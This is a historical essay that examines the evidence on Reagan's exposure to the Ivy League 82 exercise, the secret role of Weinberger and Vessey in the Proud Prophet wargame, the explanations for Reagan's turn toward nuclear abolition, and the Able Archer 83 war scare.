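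As the war went on and both sides began to use nuclear weapons, the reports multiplied. According to McMahon, nobody filtered them, and the president was "inundated" with information that should never have reached him in such an emergency. The volume of messages also clogged the lines to senior commanders, so routine and even priority messages never arrived. A video link between the White House, the Pentagon and the Federal Emergency Management Agency kept failing. In a separate note, McMahon reported that players had discussed 9 per cent of their classified information over insecure telephone lines, although the organisers had warned them in writing that someone would be listening.

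These remarks are valuable evidence of what a president would experience in a nuclear war, but they describe Rogers, who played the president in the exercise. Reagan had left by the time the messages overwhelmed Rogers.

An unnamed CIA officer wrote a more sceptical account of Nine Lives. He was on the team supporting Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and human services and one of the designated successors, and had learned of his assignment four working days beforehand. He called the exercise "a hodgepodge of both realistic and implausible play". About thirty people were supposed to manage a world war, relations with every foreign government and a country of 250 million. Soon after the two sides fired their missiles, with bombers only three hours from their targets, the main discussion in the command post turned to how to reconstitute Congress.

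The same officer thought that much of the scenario was realistic, "if overwhelming", and that it taught people practical lessons they would need. He noticed that his team had become "cable junkies", reacting to each incoming message instead of anticipating events. Schweiker had sat on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress, yet he "had difficulty understanding" the Joint Chiefs' SIOP briefing. Reagan had less experience of defence questions than Schweiker, and his briefing on 26 February lasted 72 minutes. There is no reason to assume that he left with a firm grasp of the plan, whatever he felt about the destruction it would cause.

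Officials who reviewed Ivy League focused mostly on procedure. Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense for policy, concluded that the government should prepare better for using the hotline. A CIA critic complained that some players had sent messages without considering the personalities of those who would read them. The Joint Staff produced an analysis of more than 1,100 pages and called Ivy League a "no fault exercise", meaning that nobody would second-guess the main decisions. This rule may have made senior people more willing to play, but it also meant that the review would not dwell on whether Rogers had been wise to answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones.

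### Reagan's call on 5 March

On the last day, Reagan telephoned the players from his California ranch. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, he said they all prayed "we never have to use the procedures we have tested" but that the country was better off for their work. The CIA officer from Schweiker's team confirmed a month later that the president had called the exercise directors to give them "his appreciation and encouragement".

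The call is good evidence that Reagan supported the exercise, but weaker evidence of his private reaction. His staff had scheduled the call a month earlier, before he had seen any of the exercise, and almost any president would have thanked the players and said he hoped for peace.

### Reed's "sea of red"

Only Reed described what Reagan saw on 1 March. He wrote in his memoir that Reagan sat in the Situation Room while the staff previewed the Soviet attack, and that much of the United States on the map "turned into a sea of red". The image has become the best-known detail of Ivy League 82. If Reed was right, Reagan saw a preview of the attack three days before the players faced it.

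Reed was a well-placed witness because he had organised the briefings and knew Reagan well enough to judge his mood. His memory of the location also matches the official log, which puts Reagan in the Situation Room twice that day. But he published his account 22 years later, and he had argued at the time that educating Reagan about nuclear war was vital, so he had reason to remember the effort as a success. He also misnamed the exercise "Ivy Leaf", although the National Security Archive thinks a security review of the manuscript may have introduced the error.

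Reed's own testimony counts against the idea that the exercise converted Reagan. He wrote that he was impressed at how promptly the president agreed to take part, "given [his] personal distaste for the subject". Reagan agreed before the February briefings, so by Reed's account his distaste predated them. The red map may have given Reagan a clearer picture of what he already feared.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1982) for 1 March does not mention the map or the exercise. He wrote that he had been "mainly working on speeches" for his trip and had tied up other odds and ends, and that his wife, Nancy, had left for Los Angeles. Secrecy could explain the omission, since the exercise was highly classified. Yet his entry for 4 March describes a secret meeting in Rome involving a Libyan official, so he did not keep every sensitive subject out of his diary. He may also have found the visit routine, or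 not have wanted to write about it. A short entry by a busy man cannot show that he was unmoved, but it does not support the claim that the exercise shook him.

The National Security Archive says the briefings may have strengthened Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, but that his actual reaction is unknown. The reviewer of Marc Ambinder's history *The Brink* for the CIA was less cautious, writing that Reagan "gained a true appreciation" from watching his stand-in. The reviewer also wrongly described Rogers as the Army chief of staff.

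The evidence that Reagan changed his mind is weaker still. A month after the exercise, he noted in his diary that the argument over a nuclear freeze was "heating up". He opposed an immediate freeze because he thought the Soviets were ahead, and he wanted to negotiate large, verifiable reductions first. He did not mention the briefings or the exercise. In September he signed a directive on "Enduring Government Leadership", which adopted the Nine Lives idea of dispersing and hiding possible successors. The directive shows that he took seriously the danger of an attack that killed the president, but it also continued work begun under Carter.

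| Claim about Reagan | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| He attended | The White House log for 1 March, with the planning memoranda by Reed and North (contemporary) | Well established for the first day only; he watched and made no decisions |
| He saw the simulated attack | Reed's memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive (recollection) | Probable, but as a preview; he was in Los Angeles when the players reached the attack |
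| He was shaken | Reed's memoir (recollection); the diary of Reagan for 1 March does not mention the exercise | Plausible, with no known confirmation from the time |
| He changed his mind | No direct evidence; the diary of Reagan for 3 April gives his view of a freeze without mentioning the exercise | Unsupported, since his dislike of nuclear weapons was older |

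## Weinberger, Vessey and the Proud Prophet wargame of 1983

Reagan watched part of Ivy League 82 while another man played the president. In 1983, according to people who worked on the free-play wargame Proud Prophet, Secretary of Defense Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the decisions for the American side. The simulated war escalated until half a billion people were dead. Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, later argued that it changed how the Reagan administration thought and talked about nuclear war. The official account is too heavily censored to confirm most of this.

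### The after-action report

The National Defense University, a Pentagon college in Washington, ran the game, and its staff wrote an after-action report. More than 200 people played on twelve days over seven weeks, in a fictional war that began in the mid-1980s. The staff warned that their conclusions were tentative. Censors blacked out the course of play and most of the findings before the Defense Department released the report, so the released text does not show who used nuclear weapons first or how the war ended.

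According to a short description from the Hoover Institution, which holds an archive of wargames, the participants included the State Department, the CIA, teams from many of the major military commands and an officer nominated by each of the service chiefs. Weinberger appears in the description only because "selected issues of interest" to him went into the scenario and design. These issues came through the university's Strategic Concepts Development Center, a small group that advised him on strategy.

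This passage shows that Weinberger influenced the game, but not that he played in it. The omission is only weak evidence against the later accounts, because if he was hiding his part from the other players, the staff would probably not have mentioned it in a description of who attended.

The dates are also confused. Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official who taught at the Army War College, drew together the published accounts in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. He wrote that the fighting phase began on 13 June and ran around the clock for twelve days, "over seven weeks". Twelve days of continuous play from 13 June would have ended on 24 June, so they could not have spanned seven weeks. The twelve days in the after-action report seem to include 2 and 16 May, so the players probably met on separate days in May before a longer stretch in June, which would make the continuous play shorter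 than twelve days.

### Schelling's proposal and the hidden players

Weinberger was a lawyer with little background in nuclear strategy, and in 1981 Pentagon officials and outside experts were pressing competing strategies on him. According to War Room, General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggested that he form a group to help him judge the proposals. Weinberger recruited the defence analyst Phillip Karber to found the Strategic Concepts Development Center. Karber reported directly to the secretary and the chairman.

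The idea for the game came from Thomas Schelling, the economist who had designed the Berlin games of 1961. He had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling met Weinberger and General Jones and proposed a game that would test the existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the pressure of a crisis. He wanted the secretary and the chairman to take part themselves.

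Weinberger agreed but wanted to keep his part secret. He thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and he feared that a leak would alert the Soviet Union to the game when relations were already tense. Karber therefore stood in for him. Retired Lieutenant General Ray Sitton, who had been director of the Joint Staff under Carter, stood in for Vessey, who had succeeded General Jones by the time of the game.

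The arrangement was nearly the opposite of the one in Ivy League 82. If the accounts are right, the stand-ins appeared before the other players while the real officials made the decisions. This let Weinberger try out a nuclear decision without several hundred people learning what he might do in a war, a possibility that had also worried Carter.

The organisers prepared for a year and a half, writing scenarios and rules, running a trial simulation, and holding a separate game on mobilising industry. The red team, which played the Soviet Union, included Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, and it used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The blue team followed NATO's existing strategy and a modified but realistic version of the SIOP. Schelling led the control team, which managed the scenario and judged the results of each move.

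War Room does not explain how the two leaders' decisions reached the blue team, or how long they spent on the game. A serving secretary of defense and chairman could hardly have followed play day and night, so Karber and Sitton may have settled many questions themselves. The article also names no one as the president, although only a president could legally give the nuclear orders it attributes to Weinberger. He may have been rehearsing a decision that he could only have advised on in a real war.

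### How the war escalated

The most detailed public account of the play draws on Karber and on a *New York Times* article by William Langewiesche. As War Room summarises it, the game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to establish where the attack had come from, then put its forces in a defensive posture along the whole West German border.

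The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies soon attacked. NATO's line held, but precariously in the north. The red team used chemical weapons against NATO air bases to reduce air attacks on its tanks.

When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The red team replied with similar weapons, trying to stop reinforcements from reaching the front, which then stabilised. In the theory of limited nuclear war, this was a natural place for both sides to stop.

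Both sides escalated further, to theatre nuclear weapons, which can reach well behind the battlefield, and used them on ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe. Poland suffered especially badly. The hotline, which had reportedly failed in Ivy League 82, worked in Proud Prophet. Both sides used it to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other's explanations, so it made no difference.

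The next step was to fire strategic nuclear weapons at military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad. The strikes also damaged cities. By the time the war had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia, Western Europe and Poland were in ruins.

War Room adds that the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union remained untouched. That cannot be strictly true, because Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were Soviet and European. Perhaps the players considered that stretch of the Baltic coast separate from the Soviet heartland, as Hawaii and Alaska are from the continental United States. If so, each team may have thought it was showing restraint by sparing the other's core territory, but a real Soviet leader might not have seen a nuclear strike on a Soviet naval base as restrained.

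NATO's strategy, set out in the 1967 document MC 14/3, had three stages. NATO would first defend directly at the level of fighting the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would escalate deliberately, and if escalation also failed, it would launch a "general nuclear response" against Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. MC 14/3 described this last stage as "both the ultimate deterrent and, if used, the ultimate military response". The blue team had now gone through the first two stages, and Weinberger ordered the third.

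Whenever a step failed, the strategy gave the blue team a more violent one to take. The escalation would end only if the Soviet side decided to stop. The main lesson, according to War Room, is that leaders who did not want a nuclear war caused one by following their existing strategy.

According to the National Security Archive, Bracken put the deaths in the first exchanges at half a billion and expected at least as many people to die later from radiation and starvation. Half a billion was roughly the combined population of the United States and the Soviet Union at the time. No released document shows how the figure was calculated, or whether the umpires did it during the game or someone did it afterwards. Like the American casualty estimates of earlier decades, it is best read as a rough indication of scale.

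### How much one game could show

Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense for policy, once interrupted a breakfast discussion of nuclear war to say that nobody at the table knew what they were talking about, "because we have no empirical feedback on nuclear war". Proud Prophet did not provide that feedback. Americans played the red team, so when it refused a ceasefire, the blue team learned how other Americans expected Soviet leaders to behave.

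The red team's play may have been a good guess at Soviet behavior. It fits Danilevich's account of the Soviet planners, who doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited, but it fits less well with his suspicion that the political leaders would have hesitated.

War Room argues that the outcome was not unusual, because wargames in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. It also cites a 2022 game about Taiwan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. That game showed a risk that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear, though perhaps only to a limited extent. Similar results across several games make it harder to blame the catastrophe on one reckless team, though the players in all of them may have shared the same mistaken ideas about the enemy.

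### Who the witnesses were

Most of the story comes from four published accounts. Bracken described the game in his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), 29 years afterwards. Karber talked about it in 2022 with the Polish scholar Albert Świdziński, and Langewiesche wrote about it as a journalist. The War Room article relies on these three accounts, so it is not an independent source.

That article credits the sequence of moves to Karber and Langewiesche together, so it is unclear whether Langewiesche had a source other than Karber for any particular move. It gives the half-billion figure without attribution, and Bracken may be the source. The National Security Archive takes its short summary from a single page of Bracken's book. Much of the story may therefore depend on the memories of Bracken and Karber.

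Both were in a position to know a good deal. Karber helped to create the game and, if his account is right, spoke for Weinberger in it. The description at the Hoover Institution, in which his centre carried Weinberger's concerns into the design, gives him some support. But as one of the game's creators, he had every reason to think it important. Bracken must have been among the few people who knew about Weinberger's role during the game, or have learned about it later. If he learned of it from Karber, his account is not further evidence on this point.

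*Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists Bracken among the critics of planning for a long nuclear war, the policy that the game tested. It quotes him as writing that questions about how nuclear weapons would really be used were "questions of irremediable insanity". This does not make his account false, but someone who already thought the plans insane would have been quick to see half a billion simulated deaths as refuting them.

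The two witnesses also describe somewhat different lessons. Karber stressed psychology, saying that deterrence works on the adversary's mind and that the American players had assumed the Soviets thought as they did. He also said the Soviets had answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. This is hard to reconcile with the summary of moves credited partly to him, in which the red team at first replied in kind, both sides escalated step by step, and Weinberger ordered the final attack. Perhaps the red team retaliated massively late in the game and the summary leaves this out, or perhaps Karber was describing the whole war by how it ended.

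Frank Jones writes in War Room that the censored after-action report does not provide the findings, yet he quotes it as concluding that signals which seem simple and clear to the side sending them are hard for the other side to understand. If the quotation is accurate, it is the best official support for the story of the failed hotline. It would also be a more modest and believable result than the death toll, because the teams really did have to interpret each other's messages, while the deaths were only simulated.

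### What Weinberger and Vessey are supposed to have given up

Bracken wrote that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts "irresponsible" or out of line with what American forces could do, and that these were "immediately thrown out". War Room names two of these concepts as the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, also called launch under attack. The two men also realized that limited American strikes had not made the Soviet side accept a ceasefire, although the theory assumed they would.

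The claim is plausible in a narrow sense. Weinberger had set up Karber's group to help him choose among the strategies rival experts were offering, and a game that made some of those proposals look foolish would have given him a good reason to reject them. But rejecting a proposal does not necessarily change the policy already in force. Bracken's phrase "strategic concepts" could cover both the proposals and existing policy, which included NATO's strategy and the SIOP.

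Elsewhere Bracken described the lesson differently, saying Weinberger had learned that "we were woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because officials did not understand how one would unfold. That is a reason to study crises and prepare for them better, but a person could accept it and still believe that a well-prepared government could use a few nuclear weapons and keep the war limited.

Weinberger had also encountered nuclear exercises before Proud Prophet. General Jones had invited him to take part in Ivy League 82, and Weinberger had spent much of 1982 defending the administration's nuclear plans in public. To show that the game changed his mind, a historian would need to know what he believed in the spring of 1983. The best evidence is what he and his colleagues had said up to then.

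### The administration's language before the game

Reagan's officials began talking about how to fight a long nuclear war almost as soon as they took office. Like Carter's advisers, they argued that more choices would strengthen deterrence. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon engineering official, went further than most, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and three feet of earth: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it."

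In March 1982 Weinberger signed a secret 125-page *Defense Guidance*, which Iklé had supervised. It told the armed forces to deny the Soviet Union a military victory "at any level of conflict" and to force an early end to the war on terms favourable to the United States. It also told them to keep nuclear weapons in reserve, so that the country would never come out of a nuclear war disarmed while an enemy could still threaten it. These aims depended on the Soviet leaders being willing to stop, which the Soviet side in Proud Prophet reportedly was not.

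By then the public language was already changing. When asked at a press conference that same March whether a nuclear war was winnable, Reagan said he did not believe there could be any winners. In April, fourteen months before the main phase of the game, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Richard Halloran, the reporter who revealed the guidance in the *New York Times* that May, attributes the retreat to a political backlash in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* and does not mention Proud Prophet.

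Weinberger invited Halloran to breakfast and complained that the headline made the United States appear to be plotting an offensive nuclear war. At first he defended the guidance combatively, saying more than once that a secretary of defense who did not plan to prevail should be impeached. By late summer he was writing to 30 American and 40 foreign publications to deny that the administration planned to wage a protracted nuclear war. He still insisted that American forces must be able to survive Soviet strikes and respond over an extended period.

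The letter led to a long argument in the *New York Review of Books* with the historian Theodore Draper, which began in November 1982 and peaked in mid-1983. Weinberger told Draper that "there could be no winners in a nuclear war" and that one would be "an absolute catastrophe". He may have just seen Proud Prophet when he said this, but he presented the view as long-standing American policy, which Draper could confirm by reading the annual reports of the previous five secretaries of defense. It was also close to what Reagan had said more than a year earlier.

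General Jones had also expressed doubts about limited war before the game, near the end of his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1982. He told the *Washington Post* that he saw little chance of a nuclear war "being limited or protracted", and told other reporters that preparing to fight a protracted one could become "a bottomless pit". He had been at the meeting with Schelling where the game began, so his doubts may have been one reason for playing it.

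Public statements are a poor guide to planning. On 20 May 1982, a month after declaring that nuclear war could not be won, Reagan signed a directive ordering "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". He could hold both positions because he and his advisers saw the capability as a deterrent. Milder speeches in late 1983 or 1984 would therefore not prove that the administration had stopped planning for limited nuclear use.

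### What should have changed after June 1983

If Bracken is right, the game should have changed more than the tone of speeches. The guidance that followed the 1982 document should have dropped or qualified the aim of ending a nuclear war on favourable terms, and the papers used to prepare it should cite the game. War planners should have stopped relying on launch on warning. Officials who had believed that a limited strike would produce a ceasefire should have begun to say otherwise, and Weinberger and Vessey should have linked their views to the game in their memoirs, letters or interviews. The table compares some of these expectations with the evidence.

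| Expected if the game changed policy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials soften their language after June 1983 | Reagan did so from March 1982 and Weinberger by late that summer |
| Senior officials begin to doubt that nuclear war can stay limited | General Jones said so publicly in 1982 |
| Planners give up launch on warning | It remained in use, and Reagan gained a real choice about it only later in the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive |
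| Weinberger loses interest in limited options | He later insisted on smaller ones |
| Weinberger or Vessey credits the game | War Room and the National Security Archive cite other people's accounts of what they learned |

The evidence on launch on warning is the hardest to reconcile with Bracken's account. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's briefers in the early 1980s listed launch under attack as one of his options, but the planners in Omaha regarded it as a military matter and had made it virtually automatic. Later in the decade the president gained a real choice over whether to order it. That improved civilian control, and someone who had played Proud Prophet might have wanted the change, but launch on warning remained an option.

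Weinberger's demand for smaller attack options is also evidence that he did not give up on limited nuclear use altogether. He may have concluded from the game instead that the steps between an artillery shell and a general attack were too large, but the published accounts do not connect the demand to the game.

Halloran confirms that Pentagon officials eventually stopped talking about a "winnable" nuclear war, but he does not say when. He associates the end of the argument with Reagan's evident sincerity about arms control and with Gorbachev's rise to power, nearly two years after the game. Proud Prophet could have strengthened doubts that Weinberger already had, or made him readier to act on them. But the record does not support the claim that the game started the change in language or ended official belief in limited nuclear war.

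### Whether Reagan heard about it

The National Security Archive notes that it is unknown whether or when Weinberger briefed Reagan on Proud Prophet. The two men had many chances to discuss it, and although Weinberger wanted to hide his part from the players and the press, he could still have told the president in private. But without a note of such a conversation, or a recollection from someone who was there, there is no basis for using the game to explain what Reagan said or did about nuclear weapons.

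Weinberger could still have acted on what he learned without telling Reagan, because he signed the guidance that the military used to make its plans. A draft of that guidance from late 1983 or 1984 with his margin comments would be better evidence of the game's influence than any speech.

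## Explanations for Reagan's turn toward nuclear abolition

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan proposed to Gorbachev that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, provided that the United States kept its missile-defence programme in the laboratory, and the meeting broke up when Reagan refused. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan had wanted abolition since 1945. Other writers think his views changed while he was in office, and some attribute the change partly to nuclear briefings and exercises.

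These writers are often explaining two different things, Reagan's wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons and his move toward dialogue with Moscow. Historians usually date the move toward dialogue to a televised speech of 16 January 1984, in which he called for a better working relationship with the Soviet Union. A president can have either aim without the other. Nixon, for example, negotiated with Brezhnev but did not try to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan's two aims also date from different times, so an event in the autumn of 1983 could have prompted the speech even if it came too late to explain his wish for abolition.

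### Reagan's views before the presidency

In December 1945 Reagan, then a film actor and a liberal Democrat, planned to help lead an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood, but his studio, Warner Brothers, forbade it. According to *Reagan's Secret War*, by Anderson and Anderson, who had both worked for Reagan, he had already read Norman Corwin's poem "Set Your Clock at U-235" at a dinner on 10 December. The poem called for international control of atomic weapons.

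The Andersons found no record of Reagan discussing the immorality of nuclear weapons for the next 22 years. In 1967, as governor of California, he told students that his generation had "brought a permanent terror to the world". In 1976 he warned the Republican convention that missiles could destroy civilisation within minutes. He did not propose abolishing the weapons in either passage.

Lettow cites a 1963 speech in which Reagan argued that the Soviet Union could not afford an arms race with the United States and would eventually agree to deep cuts. In Lettow's interpretation, Reagan intended the cuts to reach zero. Lettow also reports that Governor Reagan often told his aides that nuclear weapons should be eliminated, and that he came to think the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war that people could still avoid.

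Lettow argues that Reagan saw the build-up as a way to force the Soviet Union to disarm. If so, Reagan did not have to change his mind to go from building nuclear weapons to offering to abolish them. There is good evidence that he hated the weapons early on, but weaker evidence that he had a settled plan to abolish them before he became president.

### The visit to NORAD

On 31 July 1979 Reagan visited the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where officers watched for missile attacks. Martin Anderson, who went with him, later made the visit famous. In the usual story, Reagan asked what could be done about a missile heading for an American city and learned that the officers could track it but not stop it. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance quotes him as saying afterwards that "there is nothing we can do to prevent a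 nuclear missile from hitting us".

Reagan probably knew that the country had no defence against missiles before he visited Colorado in 1979, since he was already a critic of the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences. Some accounts say he learned it on that visit, a story that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* treats as one of several "oft-told tales". He had already heard about missile defence in 1967 at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. According to Lettow, he liked the idea but did not endorse the technology he was shown, because its interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

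The visit may still have mattered. The Nuclear Museum says that Reagan saw a much greater need for missile defence after it. He had seen part of the system that a president would depend on in a nuclear war, as he would again in 1982, and he seems to have come away more attached to missile defence, which he already favoured. But this is evidence that the visit moved him toward abolition only if one also accepts Lettow's claim that Reagan thought a missile shield would make abolition possible.

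### The statements of spring 1982

Reagan publicly raised the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons soon after Ivy League 82, which may be a sign that the exercise changed his views or may be a coincidence. On 23 March 1982, eighteen days after the exercise ended, an editor of the *New York Post* asked him about Soviet rearmament. Reagan said that the time had come for "realistically reducing", paused, and added, "if not totally eliminating the nuclear weapons". Anderson and Anderson call this the first record of him publicly expressing a wish to eliminate them, and count more than 150 references to that wish over the rest of his presidency.

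They connect the remark to what he had learned about Soviet forces, especially from the CIA, rather than to Ivy League. On 18 February he had heard a briefing on Soviet weapons, which he called "a sobering experience" in his diary. He concluded then that there could be "no argument against our re-arming".

Reagan did not become gentler toward Moscow after the exercise either. On 26 March, three days after the interview, he wrote in his diary that if the West could cut off Soviet credit, "they'll have to yell 'Uncle' or starve". On 16 April the National Security Council reviewed a strategy for pressuring the Soviet Union. Reed told the meeting that the United States was helping to "encourage the dissolution of the Soviet Empire". Reagan replied that a vigorous defence build-up would help in arms talks.

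The next day, six weeks after Ivy League, Reagan gave the radio address in which he first said as president that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He also told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. He had an obvious political reason to say this, because the campaign for a nuclear freeze was growing quickly and a week of nationwide anti-nuclear events was about to begin.

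Two statements Reagan made on 21 April are harder to attribute to politics, because he did not need to win over either audience. At a secret meeting on the coming strategic arms talks, he said it was too bad that they could not do what Eisenhower had proposed "on all nuclear weapons". Nobody followed up on the remark, and he went on to say, "First, we need to restore the balance." The same day, he wrote in a private letter to a Miss Virginia Adams that "we must reduce and hopefully eliminate nuclear weapons", though not unilaterally.

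By the end of April 1982, Reagan had expressed his wish for nuclear abolition in private and in public, so events in 1983 cannot have created it. Ivy League came early enough to have done so, but there are signs of the idea before the exercise. On 5 November 1981, Reagan wrote that his negotiators would ask for "total elimination of Theatre Nuclear weapons in Europe". This is limited evidence, because the proposal would have required the Soviet Union to scrap missiles already in service and the United States only to cancel a deployment. But it does show that Reagan was comfortable with elimination as a negotiating aim four months before Ivy League.

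### Missile defence in March 1983

In a speech on 8 March 1983, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and also said he hoped that all nuclear arsenals would one day be eliminated. On 23 March, he announced the missile defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech* (Dodge, 2023) describes him as challenging the accepted view that leaving the United States open to attack was unavoidable and even stabilising.

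The Wilson Center's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* summarises two cynical readings of the programme, as a political manoeuvre and as a ruse by advisers to weaken Soviet resolve. The evidence about its origin counts against the second. George Shultz, who had become secretary of state the previous summer, wrote in a memoir excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the idea had surprised him and that "the vision came from Ronald Reagan". The Joint Chiefs had supported the idea in February, but the timing of the announcement and some of its language surprised them. According to Lettow, Reagan kept the State and Defense Departments out of the preparations because he expected them to obstruct him.

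Lettow argues that Reagan saw the defences as a route to abolition. If missiles became useless, governments would be willing to give them up, and the United States could then share the shield as insurance against cheating. No adviser fully believed in this plan. Reagan's refusal to trade the programme away at Reykjavik shows how much he valued it, although he would also have refused if he had cared only about the shield. Whatever his motive, he made his most ambitious nuclear proposal before the Proud Prophet wargame began and months before the events of autumn 1983.

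### The case for autumn 1983

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer made the best-known argument that Reagan's change was sudden. She pointed out that his speech of January 1984 came more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have prompted it. In her account, the television film *The Day After*, a Pentagon briefing on the war plan and the Soviet reaction to the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 came close together and made Reagan see nuclear war as a real and immediate danger. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, but he now worried more about a war starting by mistake, which gave him a reason to talk to the Soviets.

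The television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October, six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that day that it was "powerfully done" and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is better evidence of distress than anything that survives from the Ivy League exercise, but it records his reaction to a film rather than to a military exercise.

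Yet Reagan drew an old lesson from the film, writing of the need to do everything possible "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". By 18 November he was calling it "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planning to "take it over". Shultz would appear on ABC straight after the broadcast to say that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". About 100 million Americans watched on 20 November, so the film was also a political problem for the White House, whatever its effect on Reagan's feelings.

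Fischer dates the Pentagon briefing to October, but the surviving description is in Reagan's diary entry for 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended. Reagan wrote of "a most sobering experience" with Weinberger and General Vessey in the Situation Room, where the subject was "our complete plan in the event of a nuclear attack". There may have been an earlier session in October.

Reagan had already heard the SIOP briefing of February 1982, although The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* calls the later one his "first briefing". He wrote in his diary that the chiefs had been working on the new plan for two years in response to his "request in Oct. 1981". This was very probably that month's directive declaring that the United States "must prevail" in a nuclear war, which would mean that Reagan himself had ordered the plan that sobered him.

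Reagan gave the briefing more significance later. In his 1990 memoir, he compared it with the film and said he thought people at the Pentagon who considered a nuclear war winnable were crazy. That fits Fischer's argument well, but Reagan wrote it in hindsight, after his summits with Gorbachev. The diary entry shows only that the plan disturbed him. He had also used the word "sobering" in February 1982, for the briefing that convinced him to keep rearming.

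The same entry contains the best evidence for a change in his approach to Moscow. Reagan had talked with Shultz about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open new channels. He wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should assure them, without going soft, that it did not intend to attack. The conversation appears in the entry before the briefing, so if he wrote in the order things happened, the briefing cannot have prompted it.

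| Date | Event or statement | What the date allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 1945 | Reagan reads an anti-nuclear poem in Hollywood | An early dislike of the weapons |
| 5 November 1981 | Diary: plan to seek "total elimination" of theatre weapons in Europe | Elimination as an aim before Ivy League, in one region |
| 26 February to 5 March 1982 | SIOP briefing and Ivy League 82 | An influence on anything later |
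| 23 March 1982 | *New York Post* interview on eliminating nuclear weapons | A possible effect of Ivy League; too early for any event of 1983 |
| 17 April 1982 | Radio address: nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Ivy League or the freeze campaign |
| 23 March 1983 | Missile-defence speech | Too early for Proud Prophet or the autumn |
| 10 October 1983 | Diary: *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed" | An influence on the move to dialogue |
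| 7–11 November 1983 | Able Archer 83 | The same, if Reagan soon heard of the Soviet reaction |
| 18 November 1983 | Diary: "most sobering" war-plan briefing; Soviets "so paranoid" | The same |
| 16 January 1984 | Speech calling for dialogue | Too early for Gorbachev |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power | Too late for the wish or the speech; early enough for the agreements |

### Able Archer 83

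Able Archer was an annual command post exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. *The 1983 War Scare* (Nate Jones, 2013) includes a NATO summary of the 1983 exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November. In the scenario, an enemy called Orange had already invaded and used chemical weapons before the exercise began. On the first day, NATO's commander asked for political guidance on using nuclear weapons, and NATO later simulated firing some at fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. These strikes "did not stop Orange's aggression", so NATO simulated a second round on the last morning, and the exercise ended on schedule.

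Reagan did not take part in the exercise; he was on an official visit to Japan and South Korea (Edwards, 2018, *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*). If the exercise influenced him, it did so differently from the other cases, because he would have been reacting to the fear it caused in Moscow rather than to a simulated war he had watched or played.

That year NATO introduced new procedures and message formats for releasing nuclear weapons, along with messages before the exercise that moved its forces, on paper, through successive stages of alert. The exercise ended a much larger series, in which 170 flights under radio silence had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Officers several times called B-52 flights "strikes", which Soviet eavesdroppers could have taken to mean nuclear attacks.

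### How frightened the Soviets were

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned during the exercise that Soviet air forces had gone on alert. He advised against raising the American alert in response. In January 1989, as he retired, he wrote in a memorandum that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He worried about what might have happened if he had given different advice.

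His memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate. Its staff conducted more than 75 interviews, and their 94-page report of February 1990 concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". As quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), they also had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and they criticised the intelligence agencies for giving Reagan assessments that understated the risk.

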